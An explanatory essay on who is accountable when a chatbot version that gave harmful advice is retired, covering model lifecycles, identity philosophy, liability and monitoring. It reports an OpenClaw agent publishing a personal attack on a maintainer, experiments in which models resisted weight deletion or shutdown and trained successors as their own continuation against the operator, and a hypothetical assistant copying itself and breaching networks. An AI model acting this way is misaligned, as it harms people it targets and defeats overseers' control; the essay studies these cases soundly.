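# Accountability and learning from failures across successive versions of AI systems

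## What is kept and what is lost when an AI model is replaced

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a service built around an AI model, a large program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from hand-written rules. The companies that train and release these models, their *developers* ("providers" in EU law), replace them quickly. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, withdrew Claude Opus 4.1 from its own platforms on 5 August 2026, exactly a year after the date in the model's name, according to *Model deprecations*, its list of models in and out of service. People can easily take longer than a year to discover that an answer harmed them, to complain, or to sue. By then the model may be out of service and the conversation may be gone. Who is then accountable for the harm, and do later models improve because of it?

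Both questions depend on what remains after a replacement, so it helps to know what goes into an answer in the first place.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its *weight*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as a process in which algorithms adjust these weights when the model makes mistakes. After training, the weights stay fixed. A *model version* is one fixed set of weights released under a name or date. A later release with different weights is another version, even if the brand name stays the same.

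When someone types a question, the service assembles a text for the model to work on, called the *context*. The context usually begins with a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions from the developer or from a *deployer* (an organisation that uses the model in its own service or work). It also contains the question, any earlier turns of the conversation, any files, and sometimes *user memory* (notes the service has saved from the same person's previous chats). The model uses its weights and the context to calculate which word fragments are likely to come next. The service picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

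An *instance* is one running copy of a model working in one context. A popular version runs as many instances at once, and an ordinary conversation does not change the weights of any of them. When the session ends, the context is lost unless the service has stored it.

Other software surrounds the model. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the o3-pro model in ChatGPT could search the web, analyse files and run Python code. The results of such *tools* go into the context and shape the rest of the answer. *Safety filters*, usually separate programs, check requests or answers and can block them. A router may also choose which version replies. In October 2025 OpenAI described how its router sent sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a version other than the one the user had selected. A single chat can therefore contain the output of several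 versions. To explain one bad answer, an investigator needs to know the prompt, memory, tools, filters and routing of that day as well as the weights.

### How developers make a new version

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists the stages: preparing training data, pre-training, post-training, and evaluating and improving the model after deployment. Pre-training is the long first training run, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text to predict how a passage continues. Post-training uses example answers and *reward signals* (scores that make high-scoring behaviour more frequent) to turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests.

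The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. It also finds that, since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone. A developer can thus keep the expensive pre-trained network and redo only the later stages. A successor may share most of its training with the version that failed, or very little, and outsiders cannot tell which from the product's name.

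Users supply some of the training material. OpenAI names three sources: public information on the internet, information from partner organisations, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. Through the third source, a bad conversation can help the developer improve a model, though this is not guaranteed. In a public explainer, OpenAI (2024) pointed to controls that let users delete their data, hold temporary chats or keep their chats out of training. Someone who uses these controls for good privacy reasons may also remove an example the developer could have learned from.

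### What survives a session, an update and a retirement

The most frequent and least noticeable loss occurs when a session ends. A *silent update* changes the running service without changing the model's name or notifying the user in the chat. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a problem in two settings, because users seemed to prefer faster replies, and unintentionally shortened it in the "Extended" setting too. On 22 January it changed the system prompt behind the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant. It restored the Extended setting on 4 February, the date on its note about the error. A person who chose Extended in late January for a question where accuracy mattered therefore got less computation than the setting had previously given. On 10 February OpenAI announced another update to GPT-5.2 Instant and described how the answers had changed,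 but didn't say whether the weights had. In such a case, an outsider cannot tell whether a new version has begun.

*Retirement* is more public. Anthropic first marks a version as deprecated, which means it still works but has a retirement date, after which requests to it fail. The company promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, and it gave exactly 60 for Claude Opus 4.5, announcing on 23 November 2026 that the model would be retired on 22 January 2027. OpenAI gives software companies that build on its models at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months' for specialised variants, but it may retire previews with about two weeks' notice. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these notice periods.

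A version can also be retired on different dates in different products. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, two weeks after announcing the removal (OpenAI, 2026). According to OpenAI, business customers kept access until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are chatbots that users set up with their own instructions. OpenAI scheduled two dated releases of GPT-4o to shut down on 14 January 2027 in the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model.

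The table sets out what each event does to the things that could later help someone explain a failure or learn from it.

| | End of a session | Silent update | Retirement of a version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | Unchanged | May change under the same name | Out of service; survive only if the developer stores them |
| **Context** | Gone, unless the service stores the conversation | A stored conversation continues under the new settings or weights | A stored conversation may continue on a successor |
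| **Logs** (the operator's records of requests and answers) | Remain until the operator deletes them | Remain, but mislead if they omit which settings were in force | Remain until deletion; may be the only trace of what the version did |
| **User memory** | Remains with the account | Remains | Can remain, and enter the successor's context |
| **Training data** | Unaffected; the conversation may join it later | Unaffected | Available for the successor, if the developer keeps it |
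| **Tests** | Unaffected | Still usable, but old results describe the earlier service | Usable on the successor; usable on the old version only with stored weights |
| **Documents** | Unaffected | May go out of date | Can remain, as descriptions of a product no longer on offer |
| **Staff** | Unaffected | Unaffected | May stay, change teams or leave |
| **Company** | Unaffected | Unaffected | Normally continues |

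A developer can keep a model's weights after retiring it. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the company retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in line with their number. It commits the company to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic will also keep a report on each model's deployment, including an interview with the model about its development and use. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, that model, withdrawn on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full procedure. The commitment is voluntary and does not mention old system prompts, filters or tool settings. Stored weights would let Anthropic run the old model again,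 but would not by themselves recreate the service a user had on a given day.

When a developer has published a model's weights, anyone may hold a copy, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody can recall them. The old version therefore remains available for study after it is replaced, but a faulty version also remains in use.

Stored conversations can outlive the model version that took part in them. When OpenAI removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, existing chats continued automatically on newer models. If a user reopens such a chat and asks why it contains a certain piece of advice, a model with different weights answers from the old transcript, so its reply is not evidence of what produced the advice. User memory also persists because it belongs to the account. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* of October 2026 describe each account as keeping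 its own chats, memory and settings. A mistaken note about someone's health can therefore carry over to a successor that did not produce it.

### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum*. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens narrowed the term because many people used it as loose praise for organisations that behave well, which he thought had made it nearly useless for analysis. Researchers have since applied his definition to AI.

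The actor can be a person or an organisation. The forum must be a specific person or body, such as a court, an auditor, a parliament, a professional tribunal or a journalist. Consequences range from fines and compensation to a resignation or bad publicity. The forum need not impose any, but for Bovens they must be possible, or the actor is only providing information. A developer that publishes release notes or a *system card* (its report on a model's tests, known faults and safeguards) gives a forum something to work with, but accountability begins when the forum can also ask about what the developer left out and the answer can lead to consequences.

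Bovens wrote about public bodies in the European Union. Private companies do not answer to a parliament, but they share a difficulty he calls the problem of many hands. So many people handle a decision that outsiders cannot work out who contributed what, and those people have often left before anyone sees that it worked badly. An organisation's conduct is then a mixture of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Courts and regulators often avoid this problem by treating the organisation itself as the actor, so they do not have to find a guilty individual. This works fairly well for AI developers, because a company will usually outlast both the model version and the team that trained it.

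Accountability concerns past conduct, but Bovens counts learning among its purposes, along with democratic control and preventing abuses of power. The threat of consequences gives an organisation a reason to look for better ways of working, and a public process shows others what to avoid. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) applies this idea to AI as a series of steps: a request for explanation, a response, a debate, a judgement, a sanction, and finally an update to the AI system. Kun regards the update as the aim and sanctions as a means to it. These steps describe how accountability should work, and evidence is needed to show whether sanctions lead to better versions.

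Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *No One to Blame*. Drawing on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they identify 20 conditions under which, they argue, no amount of effort can achieve accountability unless the arrangement changes. One condition, "diachronic erosion", is the gradual decay of the means of accountability as developers hand over their work, systems receive updates and standards fall behind. This closely resembles what happens when one version replaces another. However, the study is based on what scholars and practitioners believe, and does not measure how often such decay happens or whether good records would prevent it.

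*Moral responsibility* concerns who deserves blame, and it does not require a forum. An engineer who knew of a dangerous fault and kept quiet may deserve blame even if nobody ever asks about it. Bovens (2007) notes in *New Forms of Accountability and EU-Governance* that Dutch has separate words for responsibility (*verantwoordelijkheid*) and giving an account (*verantwoording*), both from the verb for "to answer". Nguyen and colleagues hold that an AI system lacks the consciousness and the understanding of punishment that moral responsibility presupposes. They treat its lack of legal personhood, which means it cannot be sued or fined, as a separate obstacle.

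*Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for a harm. It can be the last stage of accountability, since Bovens includes civil remedies among the consequences an actor may face, but either can also occur without the other. A company can pay a settlement without explaining anything, or give a regulator a full and honest explanation without owing the injured person money.

### The medication case

In a hypothetical case, a woman who takes a blood thinner asks a chatbot in January 2027 whether she can add an over-the-counter anti-inflammatory for her back. The chatbot tells her that the combination is safe for a few weeks. The combination actually raises the risk of bleeding, and she ends up in hospital. In February she clears her chat history, including that conversation. In April the developer, which runs the chatbot itself, replaces the version that gave the advice. In June, after a doctor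 asks her why she combined the drugs, she complains to the developer.

Nothing in this is far-fetched. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists misleading advice among the failures of current systems, and OpenAI has several models due for shutdown in its API on 1 April 2027. The case raises these questions:

- Who is the actor in June, when the version that gave the advice no longer serves anyone? Would it matter if a pharmacy had run the chatbot on another company's model?
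- Could the developer have noticed the failure in January, before any complaint, and what could it have done to stop it?
- After February, what record of the conversation exists anywhere, and would it be enough to explain the answer?
- Does the developer have to tell anyone outside the company, and would other developers hear of it?
- Does the law treat the April version as a new product, and does the replacement change what the developer owes for the old one?
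- What can the woman prove in court about a model that she can no longer question? What if the company has closed by then?
- Did the fault pass into the April version, or did a correction, or neither?
- Did anyone test the new version on questions like hers before release? If it answers her question correctly in June, what does that show about January?
- Two or three versions later, will anyone at the company still know that this happened?

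## Who can answer for a system that does not persist

In the medication case, a chatbot told a woman in January that she could safely take an anti-inflammatory with her blood thinner. When she complains in June, the conversation has been gone from her history for four months and the version that gave the advice has been out of service for two. It is tempting to conclude that there is nothing left to hold accountable. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

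1. An agent can answer for an action only if it still exists when someone asks.
2. The instance that gave the advice ended with the session in January.
3. The April version has neither that instance's memories nor its weights, so it is a different agent.
4. In June, therefore, nobody can hold any AI accountable for the advice.

Even if every step is right, the conclusion covers only AI systems. It would follow that nobody is accountable only if the AI were the only actor that could have answered for the failure, which is hard to believe of a commercial chatbot. The steps are still worth examining because they depend on what makes something the same agent at two different times.

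Whether an instance has ended for good depends partly on what people kept. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) distinguish an off-switch, which suspends a system while preserving its weights and state, from a kill-switch, which destroys it. They argue that on many leading theories of identity for artificial systems, a suspended system continues to exist. The distinction is useful here, although they are writing about hypothetical future systems with legal rights and judge that current language models do not meet the leading criteria for natural personhood. A company that had kept both the January weights and the January conversation could resume the session where it stopped. In the medication case, the company may still have the weights, but it cannot resume the session unless a copy of the conversation survived the woman's deletion.

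### Locke, Reid and Parfit on three versions of a model

John Locke gave the best-known account of identity in terms of memory, in a chapter he added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. He called "person" a "forensic" term, meaning one used to assign actions and the praise or blame for them. On his view, a person extends back as far as his consciousness of past actions does, so at the Last Judgement nobody would have to answer for something he knew nothing about. But Locke noted that human courts punish a man for what he did while drunk even if he remembers none of it, because they can prove the act but can't check whether he has really forgotten it.

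*The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) connects Locke's account with the idea that a model's self is a single running instance, so that a second process given exactly the same text would be a different individual. In what follows, version 1 is the January version of the medication chatbot, version 2 is the April version, and version 3 is its eventual replacement. By Locke's test, version 2 is not the person who gave the advice (assuming that a chatbot can be a person at all), and neither is version 1 in a new session the next morning. Anyone who uses Locke to excuse version 2 must also excuse version 1 as soon as the conversation is over, so replacing the model makes no difference to the argument.

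Thomas Reid published an objection in 1785 to Locke's memory test for personal identity. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard, captures an enemy flag as a young officer, and becomes a general late in life. The officer remembers the flogging. The general remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. By Locke's test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, yet the general is not the boy. This is a contradiction, because identity is transitive (if A is B and B is C, then A is C).

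Something similar can happen with models if training on old conversations counts as a rough substitute for memory. Suppose the developer trains version 2 partly on conversations with version 1, and version 3 on conversations with version 2 but none with version 1. Version 3 then "remembers" version 2, and version 2 "remembers" version 1, but version 3 has no direct connection to January. A common repair to Locke's theory accepts a chain of overlapping memories, which makes the general the same person as the boy. Applied to models, this repair is too broad, because a rival company's model trained on version 1's answers would also join the chain, and few people would expect that model to answer for the woman's injury.

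Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), replaced the yes-or-no question with one of degree. Two stages of a life are *connected* by direct psychological links, such as a memory, an intention later carried out, or a lasting belief or character trait, and they can share many links or few. They are *strongly* connected if they share at least half as many links as nearly every actual person has from one day to the next. *Continuity* is an overlapping chain of strong connections, so it can hold between stages that share few direct links. This is how Parfit deals with the general and the boy.

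Suppose, for illustration, that version 2 of a model keeps 60% of version 1's dispositions (its tendencies to answer in certain ways), and version 3 keeps 60% of version 2's. If the losses fall at random, version 3 keeps about 36% of version 1's. If a strong connection requires keeping at least half, each version is strongly connected to the one before it. Version 3 is therefore continuous with version 1 but not strongly connected to it. A real model's dispositions would be much harder to count, and it may have no memories of particular conversations, though such memories matter a great deal in human cases.

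Parfit also considered cases in which one person's psychology continues in two people. They cannot both be identical with the original, since they are not identical with each other, so he concluded that the continuation matters rather than identity. Developers routinely create this situation when they make several models from one pre-trained network. Parfit also thought that weaker psychological connections to a past self could reduce what someone deserves, and gave the example of a ninety-year-old Nobel laureate who confesses to injuring a policeman in a brawl at twenty. On this view, version 2 might deserve little or nothing for version 1's advice. For the next patient, it matters more whether version 2 has inherited the disposition to give that advice, which can happen even if no agent persists from one version to the next.

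### The diary and the transcript

Imagine a pharmacist who gave bad advice in January, then lost all memory of that month. In June, he reads about the consultation in his diary. He can't recall why he gave the advice, but he can make a reasonable guess, because he still has the training and habits that led him to give it, and he may have written down his reasons at the time.

Suppose the woman had kept a copy of her conversation and showed it to version 2. The new model has no memory of the conversation either, and it also lacks the weights that produced the advice. The transcript contains the words version 1 wrote, but no record of the calculation behind them. Version 2 can point out that the advice was wrong, and may suggest that version 1 confused two drugs, but it is interpreting the transcript as one pharmacist might interpret another's diary. It may also misleadingly write "I thought"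 about reasoning that took place in a different network.

A similar comparison appears in the debate over whether the characters that chatbots present have minds. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) discusses a case from the philosopher Jonathan Birch in which one doctor takes over from another. The paper agrees that clinical notes do not make the two doctors psychologically continuous, but argues that two running instances of the same model are unlike the doctors, since an instance that works through the whole transcript can duplicate the functions of the one before it. The paper acknowledges that this argument fails when a service routes successive questions to models of different sizes. It should fail for a successor with new weights for the same reason.

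A file of saved memories is not enough to make a system persist either. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, point out that the core model keeps no state between calls and works only from its current input, so the surrounding software has to rebuild any lasting identity from stored traces. They distinguish between information that exists in storage and information that is *active*, meaning present in a way that can affect the next output.

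Their central result is a point of logic about two conditions on the system, *p* and *q*. If ◇ means "true at some step within this stretch of time", then ◇(*p* and *q*) implies ◇*p* and ◇*q*, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose *p* is "the note about the patient's blood thinner is in the context" and *q* is "the rule about drug interactions is in the context". A model could pass a test on each of these separately and still answer her question at a moment when only one of them was present. The proof shows that this can happen, but not how often. A successor's ability to recite the lesson of January is therefore weak evidence that the lesson will affect its answers.

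*The Situated Identity Test* (2026) also distinguishes between a model's confidence that a statement is true and its support for claiming to know or have experienced it personally. Version 2 may be quite certain that the January advice was dangerous and still have no basis for describing how version 1 came to give it.

Accountability is still possible under these conditions, because people in official positions often explain events they do not remember. A new hospital director can use records and staff interviews to account for an operation from before she arrived, and the hospital can pay for the damage. Nguyen and colleagues, following the philosopher John Searle, treat being answerable as an institutional status, like being a company director. Rules create the status and give it to someone who is expected to be able to justify conduct and face consequences. An AI that has read the files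 could help such a person prepare an answer, but helping would not give the AI that status.

### Candidates for the accountable party

If the instance no longer exists, the accountable party has to be something that lasts longer. The table compares the main candidates as they would be in June.

| Candidate | Still there in June? | What it could contribute to an explanation | What consequences could reach it |
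|---|---|---|---|
| **Instance** | No, unless both the weights and the conversation survive | Nothing once it has ended | None |
| **Weights** of version 1 | Yes, if the developer stored them | New answers to similar questions, as evidence of how the version behaved | Deletion or withdrawal, at the developer's expense |
| **Model family** | Yes, while the developer continues the series | A newer member's reading of the old records | Cancellation of the series, at the developer's expense |
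| **Persona** (the named character users talk to) | Often, under the same name | An account in character, without access to the original calculation | A change of name or manner |
| **Deployer** | Usually | Its choice of model, instructions, filters and handling of complaints | Compensation, fines, lost customers |
| **Developer** | Usually | Its training, tests, release decision and knowledge of faults | The same, plus orders to change or withdraw a model |

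The persona seems a poor candidate to answer the complaint, although the woman thinks of herself as having talked to one chatbot all year. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) compares tying such a character to a single instance with tying it to the model as a whole, on the ground that the same traits appear in many instances. The main objection to placing it in the model is that the instances have no psychological connections with one another, so similar behaviour has to be enough to make them one mind. That seems too little for accountability, since two nurses can have the same manner without one answering for the other's mistakes. *Against Coercion* (2026) takes the running instance as the most coherent subject, but adds that a real digital agent would need a stable identity over time. On that view, the character lacks continuity when the complaint arrives.

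In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish two kinds of identification to work out who or what should be sanctioned. "Thin" identification connects each action of an AI to the human principal on whose behalf it acts. "Thick" identification sorts AI agents into lasting units with coherent goals. In the paper's opening story, a home assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies to improve a slow internet connection. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection.

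For an ordinary chatbot, thin identification is fairly easy, since the company that runs it also has the contract with the user. Arbel and colleagues think it won't be enough once agents act for long periods with little supervision, because the human principal can't control every decision. They want the law to give the agents incentives of their own. For that to work, the sanction must fall on the agent that did the damage, since penalizing a different one has no deterrent effect.

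One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company with human owners and AI managers. It could own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name, and each of its actions would need a digital certificate. The managers would have reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, since a bad choice could lose the company the computing power they all depended on. This prediction comes from economic theory, and much of the proposal depends on it. The organisation would provide a lasting target for accountability, because the models inside it could be replaced while its assets and debts remained.

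Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, find an older model in maritime law. When a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim. This works because the ship is "addressable", meaning that people can find it, name it and make consequences apply to it. Nobody has to believe it is conscious. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. Seizing its funds might then be the only remedy. Their proposal covers only persistent agents that keep records of past interactions, not the models underneath. It would add little in the medication case, where a company with a registered address runs the chatbot.

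When several companies or people are involved, it is still unclear which one to approach. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, argues that responsibility lies "downstream", because a model only supplies text and whoever builds an agent around it decides whether to act on that text. On this view, the agent's owner is responsible for the agent, and the end user has the final responsibility for choosing to use the service. This is plausible for a firm that connects a model to its bank account, but much less convincing for a patient who asked the chatbot because she did not know the answer and had no practical way of checking the model. If a pharmacy had run the chatbot on another company's model, Burgess's reasoning would point first to the pharmacy. But the pharmacy could not have seen the training data or repaired the weights, so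 giving a useful explanation would still require the developer's help.

### What models can learn to call "I"

Asking the successor whether it regards the old version as itself is unlikely to settle the matter, because experiments from October 2026 suggest that its answer would depend heavily on what the developer had trained it to say.

Hao and Ho took five models with published weights and trained separate copies of each to identify with one of five things: their weights, their running instance, their model family, their goal, or their preferences. Each kind of training used 1,200 short, purely descriptive questions and answers, such as the statement that "I" am a particular set of parameters and end when no copy of that set exists. Another model checked the examples to exclude any preference, intention, value judgement or claim to consciousness. The researchers then had the 25 trained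 models and the five originals choose between options in hypothetical situations.

The descriptions affected choices that the training had never mentioned. When an operator proposed to delete the current weights, models trained to identify with their weights refused 45 percentage points more often than the original models. Models trained to identify with the running instance refused to end it 52 points more often, and those trained to identify with their model family refused to end the series 27 points more often. For models trained to identify with their goals, the increase was only 8 points. There was little sign of a general resistance to change. The family models, for instance, became more willing to accept every change that left the series intact.

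Hao and Ho also described a second deployment, identical but running separately, and asked, "Is that deployment you?" Fewer than 1% of the original models' responses were yes. The figure was 70% for models that identified with their weights, 83% for those that identified with their preferences, and zero for those that identified with the instance.

The results for successors are more worrying. When the models had to choose how to set up a more capable replacement, the original models made it follow the operator in 96% of cases. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so less than half the time. In 43 to 48% of cases, they trained the replacement as their own continuation instead.

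These numbers are tentative. Hao and Ho trained each model only once, on a small set of examples generated from templates, and tested only the choices models made in written scenarios, where they could not act on them. One original model, gpt-oss-120b, reached a decision in only 9 of 64 attempts at the question about deleting its weights, so its baseline on that question is uncertain. Hao and Ho also did not ask any model to accept responsibility for a predecessor's mistake.

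These findings matter for accountability mainly because they suggest that a complainant can't establish who is responsible by asking the model. If 150 training steps can move a model from "that is not me" to "that is me", its statement about who gave the January advice reflects its training and is very little evidence of who should answer for that advice. A developer could train version 2 to apologise warmly for version 1, or to disown it, without changing what happened or what the company owes. Teaching models to identify with their predecessors so that they would "take responsibility" might also encourage the preferences about successors that Hao and Ho observed.

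### The responsibility gap

Even if a system can't answer for its failures because it doesn't persist, humans still could. In 2004, Andreas Matthias introduced the term *responsibility gap* in an argument that would rule out humans too. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can know and control what it will do. Matthias argued that this condition fails for machines that learn from experience. Their makers can't predict what they will do after learning, and their operators can't control it. It would therefore be unfair to blame either, and the machine can't take the blame instead.

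Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considered blaming the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine for a war crime committed by such a weapon. The programmer had not chosen the act and may have warned that the weapon could choose badly. The officer had ordered the deployment but could not control its details. The machine could not suffer, so nobody could punish it. Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to use weapons if nobody could fairly take responsibility for the deaths they caused.

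Both arguments have some force for chatbots. No engineer decided to tell the woman that the drugs were safe together, and perhaps no one could have predicted that particular answer. But the problem Matthias described is worst when a machine keeps learning after its maker releases it. A chatbot's weights stay fixed between releases, so its developer can test the same network that it sells. The developer can't test every question, but it can foresee that people will ask about common medicines.

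The excuse that an error was unforeseeable also weakens as new versions replace old ones. A developer may honestly have been surprised when version 1 gave bad advice, but if it learned of the error, it can't claim to be equally surprised when version 2 repeats it. Each release gives a company more evidence about what can go wrong, provided that it collects and keeps that evidence.

The standard reply to the gap is that organisations persist and can answer even when no individual chose the outcome. This works only if the forum asks the organisation about its own conduct. A company may have no good answer to why the network produced a particular sentence, but it can say which medication questions it tested, what error rate it accepted, and what it did when people complained. People at the company made those decisions, and the forum should be asking about them anyway, since accountability in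 Bovens's sense means explaining and justifying conduct to a forum.

The reply has limits. An organisation can appoint someone to answer who has no power to change anything, which Nguyen and colleagues call nominal responsibility. Companies can also disappear. As Alexander and Simon note, the state creates corporate persons and can dissolve them. Developers usually outlast their model versions at present, but nothing guarantees this. The reply also does not settle whether anyone deserves blame, the moral question that troubled Sparrow. A company can owe an explanation and money for an accident even if every employee acted reasonably.

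### Constitutive unaccountability and the OpenClaw agent

Nguyen and colleagues doubt that there is always an organisation to turn to. They use the term *constitutive unaccountability* for an arrangement of people, systems and institutions in which nobody can fill the answering role, however hard people try.

The study drew on 15 papers, selected from 472 search results, and 27 interviews originally conducted for a broader project. The interviewees were 13 technical specialists, 7 lawyers and 7 people working on the social side of AI. Diachronic erosion, the decay that comes with handovers and updates, appeared in 8 passages from the papers and 13 from the interviews. The researchers warn against treating these counts as a measure of how common it is. One interviewee asked whether a developer who had set a model's initial parameters was still accountable after it had spent six months learning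 from new data. Nguyen and colleagues add that erosion is faster when nobody fully understood the system to begin with, because the records that staff leave behind are then incomplete.

They tried the framework on an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets language models carry out long tasks on an operator's computer with little supervision. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, had proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change, and the agent then published a personal attack on him. Willison (2026) noted the incident on 12 February. While the agent was still active, The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported that nobody had claimed responsibility.

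Nguyen and colleagues detected 17 of their 20 conditions. The software had hundreds of contributors, its licence disclaimed liability, and the agent presented itself online as a human coder. No one could identify its operator for over a week, so for a time the agent was the only visible actor. Many people responded to it as such, and Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took its side.

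Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, reports that the operator came forward after six days but remained anonymous. This may explain why the two accounts of the delay differ, since someone had responded but nobody could identify them. The operator described the project as a social experiment, denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and admitted to using several models from different companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Shambaugh, the target of the attack, estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted largely by itself, a 20% chance that the operator had directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had posed as an AI. He made these estimates carefully, but without the activity logs that could have settled the matter.

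The case also illustrates the amnesiac and the diary. OpenClaw agents have a file called SOUL.md that describes their character. According to this agent's file, it would "wake up fresh" each session and its files were its memory. The file also contained an invitation for the agent to edit it. When people later tried to explain the attack, they found instructions in the file to hold strong opinions and never back down, but the operator did not know when some of those lines had first appeared. The text had persisted through changes of session and model without a reliable record of who had written it.

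The agent published an apology, then immediately went on to submit code to other projects. The apology read like a response to criticism, but there was little sign that anything had changed. After the agent stopped, its account stayed online as a public record at Shambaugh's request.

The case is limited as evidence. Nguyen and colleagues describe OpenClaw as the most autonomous publicly documented system of its kind, so it was likely to score highly, and they relied on three public sources. If an arrangement counts as constitutively unaccountable because nobody in it can answer, then effort within it will fail almost by definition. The interesting question is how hard the arrangement would be to change. Nguyen and colleagues discuss problems ranging from those that existing measures can solve to those that are impossible to solve in principle, such as making a machine feel remorse. The hidden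 operator is much nearer the solvable end, because a rule requiring anyone who runs such an agent to register it would have given Shambaugh a name on the first day. The problem is easier still in the medication case, where the woman knows which company to write to.

### Whether retraining is a consequence for anyone

Suppose the developer does reply to her and says it has trained the error out of version 2. Has anyone faced a consequence?

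Kun's "Accountable AI Markov chain" helps separate the issues. A Markov chain is a set of states with a probability for each move from one to the next. Kun's states are the steps from a request for explanation to an update of the system, and each step can fail. To illustrate with hypothetical figures, if half of all complaints led to a judgement, half of those judgements to a sanction and half of those sanctions to an update, one complaint in eight would change the system by that route. The chain also has loops, such as from an incomplete judgement back to more questions, and shortcuts from the request or the discussion directly to an update.

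Kun's aim is the update, which he keeps separate from the sanction, but he insists that there is no accountability without a sanction. Oddly, this and the shortcuts together mean that a developer could receive the woman's complaint and quietly correct the error without explaining itself to anybody. Future patients would be safer, which is what Kun wants most, but the developer would still have escaped accountability for January.

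Retraining does not punish the version that failed. The developer adjusts a different set of weights, while those of version 1 are either stored unchanged or deleted. Even if reward signals worked on a network the way punishment works on a person, they would be acting on version 2. An interviewee told Nguyen and colleagues that if you can't rehabilitate a machine, there is probably little point in punishing it. Retraining does achieve something like rehabilitation, but in a different version from the one that did the damage.

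The prospect of retraining might deter a model in advance. Arbel and colleagues argue that a capable agent, conscious or not, will avoid harmful acts if the penalty sets back its goals. Combined with Hao and Ho's results, this raises the possibility that a model that identified with its whole family would care about penalties that fell on its successors. This is speculation based on written scenarios, and a developer would have to create the kind of attachment that made some of the models in those scenarios favour themselves over the operator.

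Retraining can be a real consequence for the developer, because it costs money and may delay a release, but this depends on why the company did it. If a regulator ordered the work, or the company did it to avoid a penalty, the cost is part of holding the company accountable. If version 2 was due in April anyway and happened to include better medical data, the developer has borne no cost because of the woman's injury. Release notes announcing "improved health answers" would read the same in both cases. To tell them apart, she would need to know when the company learned of the error and what it changed as a result, though this information would not pay her hospital bill.

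## How failures in a deployed version are found and stopped

In the medication case, the developer may have first learned of the error from the woman's complaint in June. The January advice was fluent and polite, and she believed it. The bleeding started after the conversation had ended, and only the hospital saw it. To catch such an error sooner, a company has to look for it rather than wait for a complaint.

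*Post-deployment monitoring* means collecting and reviewing evidence about how a system behaves after release. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) groups this evidence into three kinds. Integration and usage information covers where a model has been integrated, such as which companies have built it into their products. Application usage information covers how people use a particular product in context. Impact information covers the resulting effects on people and society, including incidents (events in which a deployed system caused harm or nearly did).

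If a pharmacy had run the chatbot on another company's model, a different organisation would have held each kind of information. The developer would have known that the pharmacy was a customer, the pharmacy would have had the record of the conversation, and the hospital would have treated the patient. Nobody would have seen the whole failure unless these organisations shared what they knew.

### Where developers look, and what they miss

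Companies can't pay staff to read millions of conversations a day, so they screen most of them with *classifiers*, programs that sort text into categories such as harassment or self-harm. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposed framework for responding to AI incidents, recommends setting thresholds at which the monitoring system alerts a person. Some alerts will come from real incidents, some from approved activities such as security tests, and some will be false alarms.

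False alarms are a serious problem when failures are rare. Suppose 100 of 10 million daily conversations contain a dangerous answer, and a classifier catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will flag about 10,000 harmless conversations and 95 dangerous ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred will be a real incident. A stricter threshold would save reviewers' time but miss more of the dangerous answers.

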